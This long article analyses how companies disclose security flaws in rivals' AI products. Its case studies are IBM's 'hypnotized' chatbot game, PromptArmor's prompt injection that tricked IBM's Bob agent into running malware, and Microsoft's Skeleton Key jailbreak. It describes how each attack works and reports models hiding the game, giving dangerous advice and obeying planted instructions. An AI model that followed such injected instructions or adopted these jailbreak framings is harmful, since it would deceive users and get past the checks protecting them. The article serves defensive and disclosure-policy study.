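# How companies disclose security findings about other companies' AI models

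## Threat intelligence and the disclosure of flaws in AI products

Companies that sell software and security services often attack other companies' AI products and publish what they find. IBM, Microsoft, Cisco and the browser maker Brave have all done so since 2023, in many cases against a competitor's product. The practice comes from ordinary computer security, where people have argued for about thirty years over what a person or company that finds a flaw (the finder) owes to the company that makes the product (the developer) and to the product's users. A published finding can protect those users, but it can also give attackers a method or embarrass a rival, so how the finder publishes it matters almost as much as the flaw.

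### What threat-intelligence teams do

Much of this work comes from threat-intelligence teams. Threat intelligence is research on attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they can exploit, which a company publishes or sells to help defenders. It includes data feeds, such as lists of internet addresses seen in earlier attacks, and written reports on how particular groups work. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) describes the company's team, X-Force, as made up of "hackers, responders, researchers and analysts". Its members break into clients' systems with their permission to find weak points, help clients after real break-ins, and publish reports on what attackers have been doing.

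One reason to publish is to warn people. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company's analysts had caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw for which no fix yet exists) that they believed the attacker had developed with AI. Defenders can use such a warning without buying anything from Google. Publishing can also help a company sell its products. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) has an invitation to book a product demonstration above its opening summary.

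A striking public report helps a vendor sell threat intelligence by building its reputation for skill, because buyers have trouble measuring the quality of what they pay for. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined the services of two leading vendors, in a tier of the market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, yet their feeds for those groups overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average. The 14 professionals the researchers interviewed judged such services mostly by informal rules of thumb.

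*A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examines 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 of them from commercial vendors. It describes the commercial reports as primarily marketing, though it grants that the knowledge also benefits people who never pay. Vendors preferred to report on novel techniques and prominent victims. Few of their reports discussed attacks on activists and other civil society groups, who can seldom afford expensive protection. This suggests that a company would sooner publish a new attack on a famous chatbot than a dull flaw in an obscure one, although the data end years before ChatGPT. If that inference holds, published findings are a poor guide to how flaws are distributed across AI products.

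### Non-disclosure, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

Under non-disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells nobody, or tells only the developer and agrees never to make it public. The argument for this is that attackers may never discover a flaw that is kept secret. *Disclosure Choices*, a guide from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University center that passes reports between finders and developers, notes that evidence on how well this works is hard to get because the flaws stay hidden. Developers may also want non-disclosure simply to avoid bad press. Many bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope, let the developer decide whether to publish, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026).

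*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) advises developers to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and "silent fixes", in which a developer repairs a flaw without mentioning it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued the guidance with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. Customers are much less likely to install an update if they don't know what it repairs. The agencies add that a long silence does not necessarily reduce the risk, because attackers may find the flaw on their own.

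Under the opposite policy, full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, usually with working demonstration code and sometimes without warning the developer. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2007), in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"*, argued for this policy on economic grounds. He reasoned that a flaw hurts users far more than it hurts the developer, so the developer treats it as a public relations problem, and outsiders who want a repair have to make that problem worse. As evidence, he wrote that companies ignored researchers who reported flaws privately or threatened to sue them, and called flaws "theoretical" when researchers announced them without details. By his account, repairs became routine only after researchers began to publish complete details. The drawback of full disclosure is that attackers learn of the flaw at the same time as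 everyone else.

Coordinated disclosure lies between these policies. The finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. The period between the private report and publication is called the disclosure window. Ideally, users learn about the flaw and receive the fix together. The parties often also obtain a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities, so that everyone can tell which flaw they are discussing. To encourage private reports, the five agencies want developers to offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow the developer's rules. Schneier accepts coordinated disclosure too, but thinks it works only while the finder can credibly threaten to publish everything.

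Software companies used to call this arrangement "responsible disclosure", and many people still do. Microsoft dropped the term in July 2010. In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris explained that "responsible" was subjective and had caused a great deal of argument between finders and developers. Most developers defined a responsible finder as one who told only the developer until a patch came out, so a finder who gave up waiting for a company to reply and published was irresponsible by definition. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* similarly objects that the word draws attention to who is good or bad and away from the flaw.

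The new name did not settle when a finder may publish. Microsoft wanted finders to wait for the fix unless attacks had already begun or the developer was not responding. CERT/CC accepts that a finder may publish when the proposed time runs out, even if the developer objects. Its own *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default of 45 days, with or without a patch.

### Project Zero and the Windows flaw of January 2015

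Google founded Project Zero in July 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, no matter which company made it. The team told each developer that the bug report would automatically become public if 90 days passed without a broadly available patch. Under this policy, Google published the details of a flaw in Microsoft's Windows on December 30, 2014, along with working attack code (The Register, 2015).

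On January 11, 2015, Google disclosed another Windows flaw before Microsoft had released a fix, this one in how Windows handles user profiles at logon. Naked Security (2015) noted that Google had again included sample code. Microsoft had a fix ready for its regular monthly update on January 13 and had asked Google to withhold the details until then, but Google kept to its deadline. Security Affairs reported that Microsoft had first planned the fix for February and asked for an extension, then moved the fix up to January after Google refused.

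In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Chris Betz, a senior director at the company's security response center, wrote that Google's decision to publish early felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He argued that early publication mainly helps criminals, because most customers cannot protect themselves until an update arrives. He added that some fixes are harder than others, and that changing an online service is different from changing old software on which thousands of companies have built their own applications. Betz said that attackers exploit almost none of the privately reported flaws before a fix is out, and that the record for flaws published early is far worse, though he gave no figures. He also said Microsoft would not think it right for its researchers to find flaws in competitors' products, press for a fix by a certain date,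 and then publish usable details before the fix existed.

Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) countered that Microsoft had forced a self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier and was now objecting to Google doing the same.

In February, Google (2015) defended its disclosure deadline. It argued that attackers invest far more in finding flaws than defenders do, so skilled attackers often already have a flaw when Google finds it in a prominent product, and waiting quietly leaves users exposed without their knowledge. On rivalry, Google said that it treated all developers equally and held its own Chrome and Android to the same deadline. Lemos (2015), in *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*, reported that Apple had by then received the same treatment, less than two weeks after Microsoft. Google Project Zero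 (2019) later added that Google's researchers had let developers set the timing for more than a decade before 2014, and that many fixes had taken over six months and some never came.

Google had data, unlike Betz. Of the 73 bugs that the team had both reported and seen fixed since October 1, 2014, developers had fixed 95% within 90 days. That figure was bound to be high because it leaves out every bug from those months that was still open. The longer record is better evidence, with only 60 of 1,927 bugs becoming public without a patch between February 2015 and July 2025.

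In February 2015, Google gave way on the point that had annoyed Microsoft most and began allowing 14 extra days to any developer that committed to a patch date. Under that rule, Microsoft would have had its two extra days. On this evidence, the deadline probably got Windows users their fix a month sooner, but they gained nothing from Google's refusal to extend it by two days.

### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

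Project Zero defends publishing flaws before they are fixed partly by arguing that its reports fall well short of a usable attack. A report typically describes only one part of an attack, and an attacker has to build the rest. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. If the finder publishes the full text, it can be usable as it stands, because anyone can paste it into the model.

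Flaws in AI models are also harder to prove because a model's output varies from run to run. A model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and fully comply on the next. Finders therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. If the true rate is 2% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. A developer who tries the prompt ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries it 200 times has about a 98% chance of at least one. The two could therefore disagree about whether the attack works even if both report their results honestly.

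Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that a report on a model has to meet a statistical standard. A spam filter's developer learns very little from one unwanted email that gets through, but a lot from an easy method for getting past the filter. They also note that users of an online model usually cannot see which version they are using. Once the developer changes the model, outsiders cannot reproduce the original result.

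A single jailbreak may work on models from many companies, whereas a Windows flaw is Microsoft's to fix. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that someone who discovers such a jailbreak has to notify each company separately, because recipients do not pass reports on by default. The 12 reporting systems it surveyed had forms ranging from 7 to 53 fields, and it proposes a single form that can go to many recipients. If one developer finishes its fix early and announces it, the announcement may reveal an attack that still works on other companies' models.

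"Publish after the fix" also works only if a fix exists. A programmer can fix an ordinary bug by correcting the faulty lines, but Cattell and colleagues point out that fixing a model may mean retraining it, altering its architecture or redefining its purpose. A model may also remain open to other wordings of a jailbreak after its developer blocks one. Developers do not agree on which of these problems they accept reports about. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) collected 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from companies' disclosure policies and found that the companies consistently accepted reports on some kinds of model flaw and fairly often excluded others.

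Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall or patch copies that people already have. It can release a safer version, but people who want the old one can keep using it. Delaying disclosure of a flaw, for however long, does not remove the flaw from those copies.

Whether coordinated disclosure works as well for AI products as it does for other software depends on the kind of flaw. It works just as well when, for example, an AI company leaves a database of customers' conversations on the internet without a password. This flaw doesn't involve the model. A researcher can confirm it with one look, one developer can close the database within hours, and describing the mistake after that gives attackers very little help.

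An indirect prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in a web page, file or message that an AI system reads and follows as if the user had given them. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) cites EchoLeak, which allowed attackers to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without the victim clicking anything. Because an outsider's attack harms the user, a private report and a short delay before publication can protect identifiable people. The developer can often block the particular route, for instance by making the assistant ask the user before it sends anything. But the model may still follow instructions that it finds in other documents, and the same finder may report another route a month later.

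*Beware EviLLM* (2026) observes that in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and it is often unclear who the victim is. The harm depends on what the model produces and whether the user could have found it elsewhere. There may also be no fix to wait for before publishing. CERT/CC describes limited disclosure, in which the finder publishes enough for people to protect themselves but withholds the details needed to carry out the attack. For jailbreaks, this probably does more good than setting a disclosure deadline.

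### Questions to ask of each case

- Whom did the finder tell before publishing? If an attack works on several companies' models, a finder can warn one of them and leave the others to read about it in the news.
- How long did the finder wait? Ninety days is generous for an open database and may achieve nothing for a model with open weights, so the number means little without the kind of flaw.
- What evidence did the finder show? For a model this includes the number of attempts, the success rate, the version and the date, and whether the finder tried the same attack on other products under the same conditions.
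- Whom did the finder name? Customers need to know which product is at risk, but a report that names one company for a weakness common to many can mislead them.
- What does the finder sell? It may be a rival product or a defense against the very attack in the report. Google competed with Microsoft in 2015 and the Windows flaws were real all the same, so a commercial interest does not refute a finding. It is a reason to look harder at the choice of target and at any comparison that favors the finder's own product.

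## IBM tests ChatGPT and Bard, and has its own agent tested

On August 8, 2023, Chenta Lee, IBM's chief architect of threat intelligence, published *Unmasking hypnotized AI* on the company's security website, Security Intelligence. He had tried to "hypnotize" five language models, or get them to give users false or dangerous answers while hiding that anything was wrong. The five included Google's Bard and two of the OpenAI GPT models that ran ChatGPT. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor published an attack on IBM's own coding agent, Bob. PromptArmor had stronger evidence than IBM, but neither company's published account shows that it warned the developer before publishing.

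### A game with reversed answers

In *Hypnotizing LLMs*, an IBM video about the experiment, Lee recalled that he first simply asked models to give wrong answers from then on, and most refused. He then presented the request as a game that the player wins by giving the opposite of the right answer, and told the models that winning would prove how good they were. This worked much better, but he had to end with a reminder to follow every rule, because otherwise the models sometimes didn't follow some of them.

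Gizmodo covered the results under the headline *‘Hypnotized’ ChatGPT and Bard Will Convince Users to Pay Ransoms* and quoted ChatGPT advising a driver to go through a red light. ChatGPT also assured a researcher that the US tax agency normally asks for a deposit before it pays a refund, a request used in a well-known scam.

In Axios' *IBM researchers easily trick ChatGPT into hacking*, Lee explained that a model wants to win games because of how developers train it. A simpler explanation is that developers train chatbots to follow instructions, and the rules of a game are instructions. Someone who asks for the opposite of the truth and gets it has not been deceived. To turn the game into a security problem, Lee needed a second person to use the chatbot without knowing the rules.

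He therefore told the models never to mention the game, never to let anyone leave it, and to restart it quietly if someone got out. According to IBM's post, ChatGPT then kept the game going until the conversation ended and never admitted to playing.

Lee also nested games inside one another, so that a user who escaped from one would land in the next. He called this "Inception", after the film about dreams within dreams. (CERT/CC later described a jailbreak with the same name, but the technique may be different.) Lee asked for 10 layers, then 100, then 10,000. Larger models such as GPT-4 could handle more layers, but adding layers made the model more likely to get confused and keep playing after the user had left the last game. This confusion suggests that ChatGPT did not keep track of the 10,000 games it said it had created.

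### Four scenarios

Lee applied the game to four situations in which a hypnotized model might hurt someone. In one, he asked ChatGPT to act as a bank's virtual agent and to reset itself whenever a customer left. Then, in the role of an attacker, he gave it a game in which it would secretly log all later transactions and print the log for anyone who typed a code phrase. After made-up customers did their banking, the attacker came back with the phrase, and ChatGPT printed the log. This test produced the most alarming claim, listed among the results at the top of IBM's post, that models leaked "confidential financial information of other users", although the experiment involved no real bank and no other users.

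The reset was also make-believe, because ChatGPT bases each reply on the conversation so far, and telling it to forget something does not delete the text. A real bank that opened a new session for each customer, which Lee acknowledged was common practice, would discard the attacker's instructions with the attacker's session. He argued that some companies reuse sessions to make their software faster and may not clear them completely. That would be a serious flaw in the bank's software, which Lee did not test. With such a flaw, the next customer could probably find out what the last one had done just by asking, without any game.

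For his test of insecure code, Lee first asked ChatGPT for a program with a known vulnerability. ChatGPT refused, citing its content policy. When he broke the job into small steps, it wrote a web service vulnerable to SQL injection, a common flaw that lets an outsider send commands to a database through an input box. GPT-3.5 did this without comment, but GPT-4 warned the user about the flaw, and Lee found the warning hard to suppress.

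GPT-4 did worse on malicious code. It sometimes warned the user not to run the dangerous code it was writing. But when Lee told it always to include a certain library, whose realistic name ChatGPT had made up for him, it complied in every case he describes. An attacker could publish a harmful library under that name and wait for programmers to copy the code. This was the most practical of Lee's ideas, because the code looks harmless and the model cannot check what somebody will upload later. However, the programmer would have to be using a chatbot that an attacker had already instructed.

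Lee's last scenario was a company asking for help during a cyberattack. The hypnotized ChatGPT recommended opening and downloading all attachments and paying the ransom immediately. Lee granted that an experienced user would probably spot the bad advice about attachments. He worried more about the advice to pay, since nearly half of the ransomware victims in IBM's 2023 study of data breaches had paid.

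### How an attacker would reach a victim

All of this depends on getting the game into a chatbot that somebody else uses. IBM's post describes three ways to do this. An attacker could use a phishing email to swap the victim's model for another or intercept the traffic to it, an insider could give the model the instructions directly, or someone could tamper with its training data. Lee considered tampering with the training data the most likely and most worrying.

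Lee argued that hypnosis matters because an attacker could use it to control a model without the difficult step of poisoning its training data. He then named poisoned training data as the most likely way for hypnosis to reach a victim, which undercuts the post's main argument. His experiment used only typed prompts, so it provides no evidence about how easy such poisoning is or whether a game planted this way would survive training.

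Axios wrote that setting up a hypnotized model and releasing it to the public "would be quite the feat". Lee thought such attacks were unlikely to spread widely and called the current risk low.

Stealing the victim's password is simpler than any of the methods on Lee's list. In its announcement of the 2026 X-Force index, IBM (2026) reported that malware designed to steal logins had exposed more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials during 2025. It warned that someone with a stolen account could manipulate the chatbot's output or insert malicious prompts. A stolen account would give an attacker the access that Lee assumed in the scenarios. The thefts don't reflect a flaw in ChatGPT, because the malware runs on customers' own computers. The announcement gives no matching figure for any other chatbot, so the number doesn't show whether ChatGPT accounts are easier to steal than others.

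### What the press made of it

Later accounts exaggerated the finding. Lee claimed that ChatGPT stayed in the game within a single conversation, even if the user restarted the browser before resuming it. Reopening a conversation gives the model the same text as before, including the rules of the game, which makes this less surprising.

DailyAI's *IBM researchers hypnotize LLMs to deliver malicious advice* (2023) said that the models kept misbehaving "even in subsequent chats", but a few paragraphs later quoted Lee as saying the effect was limited to the same conversation. Del Principe, in *How IBM Researchers Hypnotized ChatGPT into Ignoring Safety Guardrails*, correctly explained that one person's session does not usually affect another's. He then wrote that the endless game got around this and that the chatbot would keep playing with future users, which Lee's experiment does not show.

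The claim about leaked bank data spread in the same way. VPNOverview's *ChatGPT, Bard Can Be Hypnotized to Leak User Data, IBM Says* put it in the headline. El Atillah's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT and Bard can be 'hypnotised' to leak information* repeated that the chatbots had leaked other users' financial information, but also included the limit to one conversation and Lee's view that the risk was low. Journalists took the claim almost word for word from IBM's opening summary. IBM revealed that the bank was imaginary only well into the post, and could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding the word "simulated" to the summary.

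### Five models and three colors

Lee ran his scenarios on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, and two open-weight models from MosaicML, mpt-7b and mpt-30b. In his chart of the results, green meant the model had done what he asked, red meant it had not, and yellow meant it had done so inconsistently, for instance only in some cases or after a reminder of the rules.

Axios reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were easier to trick into giving wrong answers or playing an endless game than Bard and a model (presumably one of the MPT pair) from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Both GPT models readily wrote malicious code, while Bard did so after a reminder. Only GPT-4 followed the rules well enough to give bad advice about a cyberattack.

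That last result shows why the chart is not a safety ranking. The other four models failed to give bad advice about a cyberattack because they could not follow the game. The chart gives the same red to a model too weak to keep track of several rules as to one that recognizes a malicious request and refuses it, though only the refusal is a defense. VPNOverview nevertheless concluded that Google's chatbot had "fared much better" than the others, and recommended a VPN for people who use it.

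Lee suggested that more capable models give attackers more ways to manipulate them, because they can follow more elaborate games, but are also more likely to detect bad intentions. This is plausible and fits GPT-4's warnings about insecure code, but results from five models cannot establish it, because the models came from three developers that trained them on different data with different rules. Lee told Axios that he did not know why some had resisted.

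The post does not give the number of attempts for any cell of the chart, which matters a lot for the green cells. If Lee tried each scenario three times, a model that complied half the time on average would comply in all three attempts one time in eight, and would then look completely hypnotizable. A yellow cell could mean anything from one success in ten to nine in ten. The post also does not identify the versions of GPT-4 or Bard or the dates of the tests, so nobody could have repeated the experiment on the same models even a few months later.

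The examples in the post support the conclusion that, in the summer of 2023, a user could get leading chatbots to break some of their developers' rules by presenting the request as a game. The user could also get them not to mention it for the rest of the conversation. The examples cannot show that one chatbot was safer than another.

### Notice to the developers and IBM's own products

Neither Lee's post nor the coverage in Axios and Gizmodo mentions any notice to OpenAI, Google or MosaicML. Gizmodo asked OpenAI and Google for comment and did not get an immediate response. IBM may have written to the companies privately, but there is no public sign of it.

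In its May 2015 guidelines for X-Force, IBM (2015) promised to release research findings to customers and the public only after a coordinated disclosure process, or after a set period if the developer did not respond. The guidelines covered vulnerabilities, malware, and attackers' techniques. IBM might have argued, with some force, that a game typed into a chatbot was none of these, since no code was at fault and there was no patch to wait for. But the post included the prompts, and a private warning would have taken IBM very little effort. Microsoft later showed that such warnings are possible by giving other developers advance notice of a jailbreak.

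IBM briefed a journalist at Axios, which ran the story as an exclusive on the day of publication, a Tuesday. The timing was likely to help the work get attention, because thousands of hackers were travelling to Las Vegas that week for the DEF CON conference, where they would attack the same kinds of models in an event called the AI Village.

IBM also had a product to sell. Four weeks before Lee's post, *IBM watsonx is now available to help meet enterprises' AI for business* (Yusuf, 2023) had announced the rollout of watsonx, IBM's platform for companies that want to build or adapt AI models. IBM marketed it as "enterprise-ready", with tools for responsible and transparent AI to follow later in the year. A report that the best-known consumer chatbots would lie to their users suited that message, as did its advice that people at work should use only models their company had validated and approved.

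IBM's security business also had something to gain. Lee's list of precautions included using threat intelligence, and the post ended with a link to more threat intelligence from IBM. In the video, he advised companies building AI applications to "work with people like us".

None of the five models was from IBM. The company's first Granite models, its own line for business customers, went on general sale on September 28, 2023, seven weeks after the post (IBM, 2023). Lee therefore had no released Granite model to include in the chart, although he could have tested one internally and said so.

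Lee could also have tested mpt-7b-instruct2, which watsonx had offered since July 7, 2023, according to IBM's *Foundation model lifecycle* (2025). It was IBM's own tuned version of MosaicML's mpt-7b, and the commit history of IBM's *mpt-7b-instruct2* (2023) shows that an IBM employee released it on June 14. Lee's chart included mpt-7b, a close relative of a model IBM was offering its customers, which counts against the suspicion that he tested only rivals. But the chart lists it only as "mpt-7b", and the post never mentions the connection to IBM's model. A watsonx customer would have wanted to know whether IBM's version also played the game.

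IBM's commercial relationship with OpenAI has since changed. In June 2026, IBM announced that it had joined OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program and launched a service that uses OpenAI's models to find vulnerabilities in customers' software (IBM, 2026). If IBM published a finding about ChatGPT today, it would be criticizing a supplier, so readers would have to consider whether IBM had reason to be lenient, as well as reason to be harsh.

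### PromptArmor's attack on Bob

IBM introduced Bob in the fall of 2025. Bob is a coding agent that can read and change a programmer's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. It comes as a text-only command-line tool and as a code editor. It was still in a closed beta for selected testers when PromptArmor published *IBM AI ('Bob') Downloads and Executes Malware* in January 2026.

The attack is an indirect prompt injection. A programmer downloads an unfamiliar project and asks Bob to explain it. Bob reads the project's introductory file, where an attacker has left instructions disguised as part of a security training exercise. Bob follows them and repeatedly asks permission to run a harmless command that only prints text, until the programmer gets tired of clicking and chooses "always allow" for that one command.

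Bob then issues a longer command that begins with the harmless one and also contains a command to download the attacker's program. Two defenses should have stopped this. Bob is supposed to split a compound command into its parts and ask about each one, but the check did not recognize one of the ways to join commands. Bob is also supposed to block commands placed inside other commands, but the filter covered several ways of writing them and missed one. The approval check therefore applied only to the harmless beginning, which the programmer had already permanently approved. The attacker's program, which could have been ransomware or a tool for stealing passwords, ran without another question.

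The two weaknesses call for different evidence. The first is that Bob's model followed instructions it found in a file. Whether this happens depends on the model and the wording, and PromptArmor does not report how many attempts it made or which model Bob was using. (By the time of its general release, Bob was choosing among several models, including Anthropic's Claude, Mistral's open models, and IBM's Granite.) The second, the gap in the approval check, is an ordinary software bug that behaves the same way every time. PromptArmor printed the lines of Bob's code where the missing case should have been, which is stronger evidence than Lee's chart.

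In *IBM Bob Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Apostol (2026) quotes Shankar Krishnan, PromptArmor's managing director, contrasting Bob with Claude. Krishnan said that with Claude, a programmed check would have stopped the attack and asked the user to approve the whole command. PromptArmor's report doesn't include a test comparing the two, but the claim is specific enough for anyone with both tools to check.

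PromptArmor also found three ways Bob's code editor could leak data without the user clicking on anything. In each, the editor automatically fetches something, such as an image, from an outside address, and an attacker can hide stolen information in that address. PromptArmor acknowledged that these routes were already known and affected many AI applications, though the report's headline named only IBM.

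### How much the user was to blame

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the programmer approved only one harmless command, after IBM's Bob had asked for it repeatedly. TechRadar's *IBM's AI 'Bob' could be manipulated to download and execute malware* got the attack wrong when it called the need for an "always allow" setting a major caveat and described it as "quite the stretch" that users would grant such broad permission.

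IBM had warned users about automatic approval. Its *Security guidelines* rate it as high risk for commands and recommend that anyone who turns it on use a whitelist, a short list of permitted commands, and avoid wildcards, which permit whole groups of commands at once. A user who had whitelisted a single harmless command was following that advice closely, but the attack still worked because the whitelist did not do what the guidelines implied. The warning is good evidence that IBM knew such settings were dangerous, but it doesn't make the user responsible for the bug.

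### Publication before general release

PromptArmor explained in the report that it wanted users to know about the "acute risks" of Bob before the full release, and that it hoped IBM would add protections by then. The timing did have advantages, since relatively few people were using Bob and IBM still had months to fix it. People already testing it on their own computers could also protect themselves immediately by turning off automatic approval.

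These are good reasons for a warning, but much weaker reasons for publishing the defective code and showing how to bypass it while testers were still using the product. PromptArmor could have told testers to stop using "always allow" and withheld the rest until IBM had a fix or Bob went on general sale. The bug suited coordinated disclosure well because a single developer controlled the code and could fix it with a small change.

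It is not clear whether PromptArmor told IBM beforehand. PromptArmor's report lacks the usual timeline showing when the finder privately reported the problem and when the developer answered. Apostol wrote that IBM had been "allegedly notified", but gave no date or source.

In its policy on HackerOne, a service through which companies receive reports from outside researchers, IBM asks finders to let it repair a flaw before they publish it or share it with anyone else. It aims to respond to new reports within seven business days. In *Security vulnerability management*, IBM invites reports of "AI vulnerabilities" through the same central team as other flaws, and says it does not publicly confirm a vulnerability until it has finished its analysis and issued a fix or a workaround.

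IBM asks other companies for advance notice of flaws in its products, but it gave no sign of giving OpenAI and Google such notice in 2023. The cases differ because OpenAI had little to patch in August 2023, whereas a few days' notice could have led to a real repair in Bob. Still, IBM would be in a better position to ask for notice if Lee's post had said whom he told.

PromptArmor sells a service that monitors the AI products its customers buy from other companies for vulnerabilities and changes. It does not sell a coding agent, so it was not competing with Bob. The report ends with an offer of the monitoring service. It also includes a notice that PromptArmor tracks every change to Bob's security controls, and a boast that the report reached the top of Hacker News, a popular discussion site for programmers. PromptArmor wants to reach companies that are deciding whether to buy Bob, which may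 explain why it picked a new product from a company as large as IBM. Its commercial interest does not change the fact that the lines of code are missing.

### Bob's release and the missing CVE numbers

Bob 1.0.0 came out on March 24, 2026, and general release followed on April 28. Techzine's *IBM Bob aims to make vibe coding enterprise ready* mentioned PromptArmor's finding and described the general release as Bob's chance to prove itself after a "false start". In its announcement, IBM (2026) advertised security controls "built in from day one", including prompt cleaning and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). IBM did not mention the January report in the announcement or say whether it had closed the gap in the approval check.

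Some of these protections predate the release. In an earlier post, IBM described connecting Bob to a product from the security company Palo Alto Networks that intercepts prompts to block injection attempts. Such a filter addresses the hidden instruction in the project file, but IBM also needed to fix the approval check that misread commands, which a filter would not repair.

IBM has handled other flaws in Bob in the traditional way. One entry in its *Security Bulletin* on version 1.0.2 covers a flaw in Hono, a web framework maintained by other developers, and gives the CVE number. In another bulletin, published on August 14, 2026, IBM (2026) reported memory corruption in an encryption component, listed six affected versions of Bob, and told customers to upgrade to 2.0.2. A company's security software can use such notices to find the computers that need the update. PromptArmor's report does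 not give a CVE number, so a customer who relied on those numbers would not have learned from it that Bob could run malware.

IBM specialists Ristig and Hill (2026) describe the same problem on a much larger scale in *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks*. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can browse the web, manage files, and execute code. It became the most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks of its launch. Its developers have published more than 255 security advisories, and Ristig and Hill report that flaws are becoming public faster than the CVE system can number them.

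The delay matters because most corporate tools for tracking updates depend on CVE numbers. A flaw without one may never show up on a security team's screen, even when its description is public and a fix is available. Ristig and Hill think the delay has a more fundamental cause than a backlog. They argue that the CVE system, which was built for separate, well-defined software flaws, fits poorly with agents that browse the web and combine tools on their own. They write that many important failures first appear in independent researchers' reports or developers' advisories. The public learned about the problem with Bob in this way.

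Their examples support the complaint about the backlog better than the complaint about the system. They present a flaw called "ClawJacked" as indirect prompt injection, but by their own description it let a malicious website take over a copy of OpenClaw by brute force, trying passwords until one worked. That is a conventional flaw, and CVE numbers suit it well. Oasis Security found it, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it in a version released on February 26, 2026. Ristig and Hill also describe attackers who uploaded more than 1,100 malicious add-ons to ClawHub, where users share skills for the agent. Those were malware, and no one would expect each to get a CVE number.

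The article does not say how many OpenClaw advisories lack a CVE or how long the wait for one usually is, so it is hard to tell whether agents have broken the CVE system or one very popular project has overloaded it. The article advises companies to watch more than the CVE feeds, limit what an agent may do, and keep a record of what it has done, which is sound advice in either case. It closes by offering a 30-day trial of X-Force's premium threat intelligence, which would cover some of what the CVE feeds miss, though OpenClaw's advisories are free to read on GitHub.

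## Microsoft reports one jailbreak in seven models

On June 26, 2024, Microsoft published a jailbreak it called Skeleton Key, which had worked on seven models from six other companies. Microsoft wrote that it had told the affected developers before publishing, but did not say when or what they replied. IBM's 2023 post on hypnotized chatbots, by contrast, does not mention notifying anyone.

### A warning instead of a refusal

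Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, came across the Skeleton Key jailbreak one Sunday evening while playing with Meta's Llama 3. He recalled in *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, that he asked the model about its guidelines and then whether it could change them. To use Skeleton Key, a user asks a model to add a rule that it should answer requests it would have refused and put a warning at the top. Once the model agrees, the user can ask for forbidden material directly.

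Microsoft ran its tests in April and May 2024, with requests about explosives, bioweapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. The jailbreak worked on Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. Microsoft wrote that all of them "complied fully and without censorship", though they added a warning.

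The post doesn't give success rates or the number of attempts, so "complied fully" could describe one conversation per task or a hundred. On the podcast, Russinovich said some models refused his first wording and complied only after he changed it. The seven models therefore did not all fail on the same wording, and success rates for each wording would have shown which models were harder to jailbreak. He also named Gemini Ultra, while the post lists Gemini Pro. He may have tried both or misspoken, but anyone checking the result would need to know which models he tested.

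Microsoft labeled two of the models "base" and five "hosted" without defining either word. "Base" usually means a model before its developer has trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but Microsoft applied the label to Llama 3 Instruct, which has had that training. Readers also can't tell whether the hosted models had their developers' extra filters switched on.

Microsoft was more careful about the consequences, explaining that Skeleton Key does not let an attacker read other users' data or take control of the system around the model. In an explainer three weeks earlier, Microsoft had argued that a jailbreak technique should have no severity rating of its own, because the severity depends on what the jailbreak leads to. By that standard, the same jailbreak is a minor problem in a chatbot that only talks to the attacker and a serious one in an agent that can send payments.

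### Why GPT-4 resisted

Chat models receive two kinds of instructions. The company that builds an application writes a system message, which sets the rules, and the person using the application writes user messages. GPT-4 resisted Skeleton Key in a user message but accepted it in a system message. Microsoft concluded that GPT-4's ability to distinguish system messages from user messages made it harder for attackers to override the rules.

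The comparison supports that conclusion fairly well, because the request stayed the same and only its position changed. But GPT-4o also accepts system messages, and it failed. Evidently the developer also has to train the model to give one kind of message more authority than the other. GPT-4 may also have resisted because people had spent longer attacking it. Russinovich said that in early 2023 Microsoft's testers were finding new ways to break it every few days, and that it became harder to break as OpenAI worked on what they found.

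The protection does little against an attacker who can write the system message. Most applications don't let users do this, but anyone using GPT-4's API can.

The exception also happened to suit Microsoft, which relied on GPT-4 for its AI assistant, Copilot. On the podcast, Russinovich described Copilot as a free way to use GPT-4. Microsoft still updated Copilot against Skeleton Key, which suggests that it did not consider GPT-4's resistance sufficient.

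### What "before publication" meant

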